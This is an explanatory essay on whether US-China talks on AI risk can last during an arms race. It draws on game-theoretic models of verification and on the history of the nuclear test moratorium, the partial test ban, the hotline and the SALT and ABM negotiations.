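# Can AI risk talks between great powers survive an arms race? The record of nuclear, biological and cyber arms control

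## Why rivals talk about risk while they compete

States that compete over a weapon have often negotiated about its dangers at the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union did so over nuclear weapons for more than three decades, and the United States and China are now trying to do the same with artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The Chinese text uses the term AI, while the American text uses "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's term for AI since that month.

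In November Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. In an interview afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The two countries are racing to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and to acquire compute, the chips and processing that train and run those models.

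Bessent said the agreement on human involvement had nothing to do with competition. That is easy to believe because the agreement is about who orders an attack. A promise to stop training larger models, however, would directly limit the competition.

### Talks, warnings, limits and pauses

In an arms race, each state builds up a capability largely because its rival does. Two racing states can still hold a risk dialogue, which is the least demanding step they can take together. It consists of official talks about dangers both sides share and need not restrict what either builds. They can also adopt confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as giving notice of a military exercise, that reduce misreading without limiting forces. A crisis channel, such as a hotline, is a standing line for messages between governments in an emergency. Incident notification is a warning from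 one state to another that something dangerous has happened or may be misread.

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats the new US–China arrangements as confidence-building measures. They would not slow innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and they have no enforcement or verification, so Lonergan does not count them as arms control.

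A limit, which is an agreed ceiling or ban on a weapon, activity or capability, requires more of states than talks do. A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary halt to an activity, which states can declare in parallel or by agreement. A partial agreement covers some weapons or activities and leaves states free to compete in the rest. Limits and pauses raise the problem of verification, which means checking that the other side keeps an agreement. A state can do part of this from outside with its own satellites, seismometers and other sensors, which diplomats call national technical means, but it needs the rival's cooperation for the rest.

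Acton, McDonald and Vaddi, in a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, define "arms control" differently from Lonergan. They use the phrase in its original sense, for every form of military cooperation between potential adversaries that aims at mutual security, which would include a hotline. This broad usage invites people to read any negotiation as a sign of restraint. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) observes that scholars and commentators often take the mere existence of negotiations as evidence that states have become more cooperative.

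"Survive" also means something different for each kind of agreement. Talks survive if officials keep meeting after the competition turns harsher and still tell each other something useful. A crisis channel survives if somebody answers it in an emergency, not merely if both governments maintain the line. A limit survives if both states stay under the ceiling even in years when one of them could gain by breaking it. A pause is meant to be temporary, so it succeeds if both sides keep to it for the agreed time, and it is more successful if they use that time to agree on something lasting.

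### The security dilemma and the interest enemies share

States that want only safety can still end up in an arms race. No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, so each looks after itself. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains the resulting dilemma: many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. Other states had reason to fear it whatever the British intended.

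The dilemma gets worse when leaders do not see it. In 1949 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that any nation which thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the proverb about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. On that reasoning, a rival that objects to another state's arms proves its own bad intentions. Jervis also describes the opposite mistake, made by British leaders in the 1930s. With the origins of the First World War in mind, they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom they could reassure.

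Around 1960 a group of American strategists applied this kind of reasoning to arms control. Two of them, the economist Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, wrote in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that the military relationship with potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition" (reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control*, 2009). Both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, to hold down the costs and risks of the competition, and to limit the violence if war comes.

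The danger they had most in mind was a war that neither government wanted. If each side's bombers and missiles are easy to destroy on the ground, whoever strikes first gains a great deal. Each side knows that the other might strike out of fear, and knows that the other knows it too, so a false alarm gives both a reason to fire before it is too late. Both would be safer if each had less to gain from striking first.

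Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay that first appeared in 1960, insisted that this common interest "does not depend on trust and good faith". He thought that pretending to trust each other might even get in the way, since two enemies need a clear head to see what they really have in common. He also allowed for restraint without a treaty, in which each side holds back for as long as the other does, and for that reason he counted the nuclear test moratorium then in force as real arms control. Unwritten restraints of this sort need a simple boundary that both sides can recognise, so a halt to all tests is more likely to last than a halt to tests of certain sizes in certain places.

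In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Robert Jervis pointed out how bold Schelling and Halperin's argument had been. Even hardened cold warriors accepted that Washington and Moscow could negotiate about some things, but Schelling and Halperin located the common interest in military policy itself, where most people expected the conflict to be sharpest. The argument is weaker if the rival is highly aggressive, because some measures that are good for stability are then bad for defence, and a state may have cause to want its enemy's missiles vulnerable. Jervis also credited the great advances in arms control under Mikhail Gorbachev mainly to political change inside the Soviet Union, and less to clever ideas or new technology, which suggests that a shared interest may exist for decades before governments act on it.

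### When restraint pays

A shared interest in avoiding accidents does not by itself give either side a reason to stop building. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in the theory of cooperation, shows the difficulty. Two states each choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

In a single round, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, because it yields 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Planners sometimes do not consider that outcome. In a British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, W. G. Nicholson weighed building a railway towards the Persian–Afghan border. He compared the cases in which Britain built alone, Russia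 built alone and both built, and favoured building, but he did not mention the case in which neither built.

Repetition changes the calculation, because a state that cheats now can lose the benefits of restraint later. Suppose each side restrains itself until it detects cheating and then races for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next round relative to the present one. Let k be the number of rounds before the other side detects cheating and answers it. Steady restraint is worth 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat collects 5 for k rounds and 1 ever after, which comes to (5 − 4δ^k)/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

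δ^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The table gives the smallest δ at which restraint lasts, for the original prize and for a prize of 20.

| Payoff for cheating alone | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Slow detection makes a deal much harder to sustain. A government that values the next round at 70 percent of the present one will keep a deal if its rival can respond to cheating after one round, but will break it if the response takes two. A bigger prize makes a deal harder still to sustain. With 20 at stake, the government must value the future almost as much as the present to keep the deal, even if its rival can respond after one round.

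Beliefs about the race matter here as much as the technology. Lonergan quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins". A leader who believes that expects a very large prize for getting ahead and few chances for a rival to punish cheating after the race ends. Both beliefs, true or not, make restraint harder to sustain.

Cooperation would be easier to sustain if mutual restraint were worth more. Raising its value from 3 to 4 would lower the threshold at k = 1 from 0.50 to 0.25. Jervis recommends raising the gains from cooperation and splitting a large bargain into small steps, so that no single act of cheating wins much. Inspection also helps, by shortening k.

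The game is a simplification, and its formula surprisingly leaves out the payoff of 0 that a state gets when it restrains itself while its rival races. The formula tests only whether a state gains by cheating. Yet Jervis thinks the fear of being cheated drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. A government with that fear may refuse a deal that its rival would have kept.

The game also assumes that nobody mistakes honest behaviour for cheating, that the payoffs don't change, and that each state acts like one person with a continuous memory. In practice, leaders cannot bind their successors, and weapons do not keep the same meaning for long. Schelling warned that a satellite that gives both sides welcome warning one year might look like an aid to surprise attack the next. States also have reasons to negotiate besides escaping a bad outcome. According to *The Purposes of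 Arms Control*, successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including gaining an advantage over the other side.

If a mutual race became the worst outcome for each side, worse even than restraining itself while the other raced, the game would become what theorists call Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will not give way. Jervis notes that valuable cooperation invites the same tactic, because a side that can credibly threaten to walk out can demand concessions for staying. By that logic, either government could use a risk dialogue that both value as leverage.

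### Why a warning asks for less

A warning about an accident works differently, as a second set of invented numbers shows. Two states are racing, and neither intends to stop. One has an accident, and there is a one-in-five chance that the other will mistake it for an attack and retaliate, inflicting a loss of 10. The first state's expected loss from staying silent is therefore 2. Suppose the rival would believe a warning, and sending it would mean a loss of 0.5 from embarrassment and revealed secrets. The warning then leaves the state 1.5 better off in the same round. This result doesn't depend on δ or k, and neither state has to give up a weapon.

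Acton and colleagues describe one such case. China is developing an early-warning system that could let it launch its nuclear forces before an attack destroyed them, but the system might mistake an American missile test for an attack. Washington gives up little by announcing a test beforehand, and the notice lowers a danger that both countries face. Schelling argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that an accident leads to war only if people decide to start one. Preventing war therefore requires influencing that decision as well as preventing accidents, which is why a message can help so much.

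Silence can be the better choice when an accident exposes a serious weakness or reveals a programme the government had denied, because the harm from warning the rival may then exceed 2. The rival may also suspect that the warning is a trick. And a government cannot report an incident that its own laboratories have missed or hidden from it. A state can overcome these obstacles without slowing down, so a working incident channel is poor evidence that the two governments could agree on a limit.

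### The transparency–security trade-off

The game took the delay k as given, but rivals could shorten it by letting inspectors in. In the extreme case, a rival responds before the cheater has gained anything, so k is 0, δ^k equals 1, and restraint holds however large the prize. If inspection can do that, it is odd that states so seldom agree to it.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute the problem to a transparency–security trade-off. Inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that a rival can exploit. For example, a visit that proves a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base.

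Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. The arming state can stay closed, so that the watcher depends on spies and satellites, or it can open itself to inspection. Call the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period λ, and the chance that the watcher catches an effort which has not yet succeeded τ. The effort costs c. Success brings a gain G over what the state would get if its rival caught and punished it. S is the value that a deal saves both sides by sparing them the race or a war. (The letters c and G replace the paper's own notation, which uses k for the cost.) A deal without inspection can hold only if

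δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the most a cheating state could lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered, either because it succeeds and the new weapon is visible to everyone or because the monitoring state detects it first. When weapons are quick to build or decisive once built, the monitoring state must be better at detecting cheating.

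If spies and satellites cannot provide a high enough τ, inspection has to make up the difference. The inspecting state must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that it would rather use what it has learned to attack or arm than keep the bargain. If no level of openness meets both conditions, there is no deal. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal always exists when inspection reveals nothing of military use, no matter how strong the temptation to cheat.

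The trade-off is most severe when a banned item is small, quick to make, spread over many sites or hard to tell from civilian goods, and when it is kept close to other secrets. The paper compares cyber weapons with warships, which are large and don't resemble anything in civilian use.

The great powers' negotiations between the world wars fit this account well. The Washington and London naval treaties capped large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. Limits on aircraft were harder to check because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. The powers never agreed to limit air and ground forces. Checking such limits would have required inspectors, and the British Admiralty feared that they would find British stocks of war material dangerously low. France might then have stopped believing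 Britain's promise to defend it.

In Iraq the same problem helped cause a war. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam's life, and American intelligence officers had penetrated earlier inspection teams while Washington was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Senior US officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

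Coe and Vaynman also argue that without the trade-off, the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war. This is hard to accept as it stands, because by their own account the United States was trying to remove Saddam throughout the period, and proof of disarmament might not have satisfied it. Other scholars see domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks have so much influence only because the trade-off rules out the strict inspections that would answer their objections.

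The US–Soviet negotiations provide more hopeful evidence. Coe and Vaynman find that most agreements covered weapons each side could count from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was an exception. It became possible after American negotiators dropped their demand to inspect anywhere at any time and proposed a sensor at a single factory. The sensor could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

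AI could fall on either side of this line. The data centres that train frontier models are large and hard to hide, like a shipyard. The models are software that anyone can copy, and the same model may serve a bank and an army. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) write that governments facing any dual-use technology want to curb costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. A neutral inspector who reported only whether each side was complying could in principle escape the trade-off, but Coe and Vaynman point out that both rivals would have to trust the inspector to do the job and keep their secrets.

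## The nuclear test moratorium and the partial test ban, 1958–1963

From early November 1958 until September 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded no nuclear weapons while their diplomats met in Geneva to try to make the halt permanent. The moratorium is the closest precedent for the pauses in frontier AI development that some people now propose, because the two leading rivals both stopped testing and kept negotiating.

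Fear of fallout led to the moratorium. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Bravo released energy equal to 15 million tons of TNT, where its designers had expected 8 million. Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of one of the crew. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. President Dwight Eisenhower worried that testing was hurting his country's reputation, and complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the weapons, wanted to keep testing. On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the others did. It had finished a large series of tests nine days earlier, and an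 American series was due to start in a few weeks.

### What the experts promised

Eisenhower wanted scientists to establish first whether anyone could police a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that the question was political but gave way, and the Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958.

The experts could easily detect explosions in the air and the oceans from their sound waves, radio pulses and radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion leaves only seismic waves, which look much like those of an earthquake. The experts had data from just one such test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier shot in Nevada in 1957. They proposed to distinguish explosions from earthquakes by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so every distant seismometer should first register an upward jolt. An earthquake pushes rock outwards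 in some directions and pulls it inwards in others, so some seismometers should first register a downward jolt.

The size of the monitoring network depended on the smallest explosion it had to identify. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), two American physicists calculated that the network would need some 650 stations to identify 90 percent of seismic events as large as a one-kiloton blast. The Soviet delegation offered 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British scientists, suggested aiming for five kilotons, and both sides accepted a version of his plan, with 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. The network would leave between 20 and 100 events of five kilotons or more unexplained each year, and inspectors would have to visit the sites.

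Herbert Scoville, an American intelligence official, thought the Soviet Union wanted an agreement. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, he pointed out that Soviet scientists had accepted the principle of inspection, 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet territory, each with a staff of 30 or more, and foreign observers on some flights over it. They had also pressed for a network sensitive to one kiloton, which a government that meant to cheat would be unlikely to request. Scoville predicted that Moscow would openly abandon a moratorium rather than risk being caught violating it. The conference did not settle who would order an inspection. The Western delegations wanted every suspicious event to trigger one, while the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each power.

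### New data and the big hole

In October 1958, just before the treaty talks opened, the United States carried out another series of underground tests, Hardtack II. In January the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told the Soviet delegation that the results seemed to show the network would identify 90 percent of events only from about 20 kilotons upwards, four times the yield that the experts had promised. This looked like a retreat to the Soviet government, which had accepted the experts' report as the basis for a treaty. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, predicted that Moscow would see "a breach of faith".

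Scientists from both countries argued over the data in Geneva at the end of 1959. Much depended on how to convert an explosion's yield Y, in kilotons, into a seismic magnitude M. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, gives the two formulas:

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

The American and Soviet formulas for estimating a test's seismic magnitude from its yield agree at about 45 kilotons and diverge below that. For a one-kiloton test, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so the Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide above the magnitude of such a test, while the Soviet scientists expected 3,000. The Soviet team had left out readings from a band of distances where the structure of the Earth weakens the waves. The Americans used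 every reading and accused their opponents of statistical tricks. According to Barth, no Soviet scientist defended the American seismograph and no American criticised it.

Both formulas were wrong, and both underestimated the signal from explosions on Soviet territory. Richards and Zavales quote later measurements that put a one-kiloton test in Nevada at magnitude 3.92, between the two estimates. At the main Soviet test site, where the rock carries the signal better, the figure is 4.45, higher than even the Soviet scientists had claimed. In 1959 the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that the Soviet Union and China had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales put the true number at about zero. Part of the error came from overcounting small Soviet earthquakes. Burr and Montford add that the Air Force kept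 this work so secret that the error took years to find.

The other blow was a theory from Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force. He argued that a tester could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a very large underground cavity. If the walls are far enough away, the pressure does not permanently crush the rock, which springs back and sends out a much weaker seismic wave. Latter estimated that the wave could be up to 300 times weaker, so a 300-kiloton explosion would look like a one-kiloton explosion. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a test ban, helped present the theory in Geneva and later recalled that the Russians seemed stunned that Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale.

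The physics was sound, but the engineering was doubtful. An American panel thought a tenfold reduction was more likely, and experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 supported the principle but showed a factor below 300. Another adviser estimated that hiding a ten-kiloton test would take a hole of about a million cubic metres. The United States tried to prepare a cavity for a shot of only 100 tons, with no need to hide the work. By 1965 it had spent more than the planned $3.2 million and had not begun to dig the cavity. The panel and the adviser had both reported by the summer of 1959, but opponents of a ban needed only to show that nobody could rule out cheating.

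### A pause without a treaty

The three governments never signed anything that obliged them to stop testing. In August 1958, Eisenhower had promised to suspend US tests for one year from the start of negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". All three powers then hurried through as many tests as they could before the talks opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union kept testing for a few days afterwards. Eisenhower protested in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), but the United States did not test in reply.

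Even this one-sided pledge expired at the end of 1959. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) declared the United States "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" and promised only to announce any test in advance. He added that weapon research and laboratory experiments would continue. Yet the pause lasted another twenty months, mostly because leaders feared being blamed for ending it. Vice President Richard Nixon observed in December 1959 that Eisenhower could hardly announce new tests with a summit and a trip to Russia ahead, and John F. Kennedy shared this worry about world opinion after he took office in 1961.

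In the spring of 1960 the negotiators came close to an agreement. The United States proposed to ban all tests except underground ones below seismic magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted, on condition that the powers also refrain from smaller tests while they studied detection together. Eisenhower agreed to refrain from those tests for a year. He and Khrushchev were to settle the final length of this moratorium and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May.

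On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed. Burr and Montford write that this ended the chance of an agreement there. The summit might have failed anyway, since the two sides were far apart on inspections in July, when the Soviet delegation offered three a year and the Western powers wanted twenty. The Geneva talks continued in a worse mood. France had exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February, and Soviet diplomats complained that the United States was using the talks to gain time for French weapons research.

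The pause also created suspicion, because nobody had built the monitoring network. Some American officers accused the Soviet Union of testing in secret, and the head of the CIA told Kennedy that catching a small Soviet test would be a "matter of luck". By the summer of 1961, with a crisis building over West Berlin, both governments were moving towards new tests. Kennedy told his advisers in early August that "we should clearly resume testing fairly soon". The Soviet Union resumed first, announcing its decision on 31 August and testing the next day, much as Scoville had predicted. On 30 October it exploded a bomb of at least 50 megatons, the largest ever tested.

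In the terms of the repeated game, the delay before detection was close to zero, because American acoustic sensors picked up the first explosion. Moscow's advantage came from its preparations. In *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, an official American record, Scoville estimates that the Soviet Union had been organising the series since the spring and says that design work had gone on vigorously "ever since 1958". A panel under Bethe reached a similar view and found that the new tests had brought sizable gains in the power of Soviet weapons for their weight. The American laboratories had also kept designing weapons, but their government had not even let them buy cable for new tests, in case it looked like a plan to break the moratorium. When Kennedy ordered a test in response, the most they could manage on 15 September was 2.6 kilotons.

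The moratorium stopped test explosions, and the fallout from them, for almost three years. It did much less to slow weapons development, and it favoured whichever side prepared more thoroughly for its end.

### Talks during the heaviest testing

The two powers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, with a greater total yield than in any other period of similar length. Yet the talks barely stopped. Two days after the Soviet Union resumed testing, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that would not require international inspection, but Khrushchev rejected it. The Geneva conference broke up in January 1962, but by March the same governments were negotiating again in the new Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee.

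Research on detection continued. Before 1960 the US government spent about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology. After Hardtack it began Project Vela, a far larger programme that paid for some 125 standard seismograph stations around the world. By 1962 Vela had shown that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, rather than the 100 estimated earlier. American officials now expected only 10 to 15 of them to remain unidentified.

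The dispute over inspections therefore narrowed to a number, which the two sides approached from opposite ends.

| Date | Western position, inspections a year | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | no agreed change | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7, with 5 authorised in private | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | dropped for a partial ban | none |

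If a country hides one test among N unexplained events and inspectors pick q of those events at random, the chance that they visit the test site is q/N. In 1960 American officials wanted to inspect about 20 of 100 events above the threshold, which would have given a 20 percent chance. With the 10 to 15 events expected in 1962, the three inspections Khrushchev offered would have given a chance of 20 to 30 percent. By this measure, his offer provided at least as much deterrence as Washington had asked for two years earlier. If a government hid one test a year for five years, and each test had a 20 percent chance of being inspected, there would be a 67 percent chance that inspectors visited at least one test site.

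The comparison makes the Soviet offer look somewhat better than it was. By 1962 Washington wanted to ban underground tests of every size, which meant that many smaller events also counted. Inspectors at the right place might find nothing, because the proof could be hundreds of feet underground, but that objection applied to eight or twenty inspections as well.

Politics explains more of the deadlock. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, where conservatives in both parties thought even his existing terms too weak. Khrushchev believed that inspectors would be spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". The visits that could prove compliance would also have exposed how few weapons he had, a clear example of the transparency–security trade-off. His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had said that he valued inspection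 partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union.

### The missile crisis and the hotline

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for about two weeks the two countries were close to war. Both leaders came out of the crisis more eager for an agreement. In December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that, now the crisis was over, they could solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests, and he accepted two or three inspections a year. He believed this met an American offer, because he understood that the US negotiator Arthur Dean had mentioned two to four. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that Dean had said eight to ten.

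The two sides also discussed placing sealed automatic seismographs, or "black boxes", on Soviet soil, which would need no resident staff. The United States thought seven might be enough, and the Soviet Union would accept three. Talks in New York ended in January 1963 with both numbers unresolved. According to *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from the time on Papers Past, the Western powers offered in April to spread about 30 inspections over seven years. That is slightly more than four a year, but Khrushchev was by then hinting that he might withdraw even his offer of two or three.

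The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a crisis channel much more easily. Both had proposed better communications in 1962, but as part of sweeping plans for general disarmament, and the Soviet Union would not separate the idea from the rest of its plan. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States suggested discussing it separately. The two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963) about six months later, on 20 June. Semyon Tsarapkin, one of the signatories, had represented Moscow in the failed talks on inspections that January.

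The hotline was a pair of teleprinters connected by a telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio link through Tangier in reserve. Each side wrote in its own language and supplied the code tapes that the other needed to read its messages. Each also agreed to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. Kennedy (1963), in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, called the line a "limited but practical step". The United States used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to explain the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean, and it carried messages again during the 1973 war. Because the hotline limited no weapons and required no inspections, the two governments could agree on it even while they were deadlocked over a fourth inspection.

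### The treaty and the move underground

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that excluded underground tests. When the American envoy Averell Harriman and his British colleague Lord Hailsham reached Moscow, Khrushchev withdrew all his concessions on inspection, so they settled for the partial ban. The negotiators finished the text in ten days. The three governments signed it on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October.

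The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, and a party can withdraw with three months' notice. The treaty has no verification provisions because the parties expected to rely on their own national technical means, which were good enough to detect tests in the air and the oceans. An American panel had warned in 1962 that tests in space or in inland waters would be difficult to detect, but the governments accepted that risk.

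Eisenhower offered a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, but Khrushchev refused it and its successors for four years. By the time he changed his mind, the Cuban crisis had frightened both him and Kennedy. He was also quarrelling openly with China, which was about to build a bomb, and Harriman thought that he wanted to isolate Beijing. Both countries had less to lose from a ban, because they had just finished enormous atmospheric test series and had learned to test underground, and American strategists had less use for very large warheads. Detection does not explain the change, since atmospheric tests had been easy to detect all along.

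There had been one fully contained underground test before the experts met in 1958. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 by six countries in the three decades after 1963, or about one a week. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2000) lists 210 American tests in the atmosphere, all before the treaty. The Soviet Union had carried out 221 by then, and neither country tested in the atmosphere again. But American tests of all kinds rose from an average of 19 a year in the 1950s to 43 a year in the 1960s.

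This was partly a concession to get the treaty ratified. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate, supported it on condition that the government kept up an extensive underground testing programme and stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests. Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, thought Kennedy had paid "a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament".

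The treaty was a clear success as a public health measure. In a 2001 study, two US health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States alone. France and China never signed and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but on a much smaller scale.

The treaty's effect on the spread of nuclear weapons is harder to judge. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, credits the treaty with slowing the spread by making tests much more expensive. But American intelligence analysts concluded in 1964 that the cost of testing underground would not deter a new nuclear power.

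Evidence that the treaty built habits of agreement is mixed too. Underground tests sometimes leaked, and in January 1965 the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told the Soviet ambassador that debris from a Soviet test had crossed the Soviet border. The ambassador denied it. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) documents that after several more such exchanges, the two governments tacitly agreed to keep these incidents out of the press. They had learned to handle a possible violation without a crisis, but they were also protecting their test programmes from the public anger that had produced the moratorium.

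Critics were therefore largely right that the treaty relieved public pressure while the arms race went on, though this does not mean that governments gave up a complete ban to get it. In 1963 Khrushchev would accept no inspectors, and the Senate would probably have rejected a complete ban without them. The loss of public pressure did its harm later. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as American officials had wanted in 1963, even without the network that the experts had designed, but no American president seriously attempted a comprehensive ban until Jimmy Carter, who took office in 1977.

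## Nuclear arms limits agreed during the Cold War build-up, 1967–1991

The Partial Test Ban Treaty restricted where states could test nuclear weapons but not how many they could build. By 1967 the United States had stopped adding long-range missiles, with 1,054 on land and 656 on submarines, and the Soviet Union was catching up fast. Both were developing anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems to shoot down incoming missiles. The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought these defences would worsen the arms race. A state that fears its missiles will not get through can build more of them, usually for less than the defence costs. Both sides then spend more without becoming safer.

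### From Glassboro to Helsinki

President Lyndon Johnson put this concern to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* reports that Johnson asked twice over one lunch when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin named no date. He said that talk of cutting military budgets was academic while the United States was spending more than $20 billion on the Vietnam war, and he wanted Israel to leave the Arab territory it had captured that month. The two sides also disagreed about which weapons were the problem. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* reports that Kosygin blamed offensive weapons for the world's tensions and was shocked that McNamara had compared offensive and defensive weapons by price.

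A year later Moscow agreed to discuss both kinds. In a letter to Johnson (1968), Kosygin proposed that negotiations open in Geneva on 30 September, and the White House prepared a summit announcement for 21 August. On 20 August Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia to stop its communist government's reforms. The Soviet leadership had approved the letter two days earlier, so it apparently expected to go ahead with both the talks and the invasion.

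The Office of the Historian recounts that Johnson was sounding out the Soviet ambassador about missile talks again by September 1968. His senior advisers still favoured a summit after Richard Nixon won the November election, but Nixon let Moscow know that he objected. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, more than thirteen months after Kosygin's date. The invasion accounts for only part of that delay, since Nixon took office in January and then spent months on a policy review.

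The lost year mattered because the United States had begun testing missiles with several warheads in 1968. A ban would have been easiest to check before those tests were complete, since satellites that photographed missile silos could not count the warheads inside.

### What the 1972 agreements limited

The negotiators first had to decide which weapons to count. The Soviet side wanted to include any weapon that could reach the other side's territory, which covered American bombers in Europe and on aircraft carriers but not Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. The United States wanted to count only intercontinental weapons. The Soviet side then proposed limiting only missile defences, and the Americans refused. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the two governments' leaders broke the deadlock in May 1971 by agreeing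 to work on a permanent treaty on missile defences and a temporary deal on offensive missiles. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed both in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty also banned the development and testing of sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based defences. Either party could withdraw with six months' notice if it judged that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, and the United States did so in 2002.

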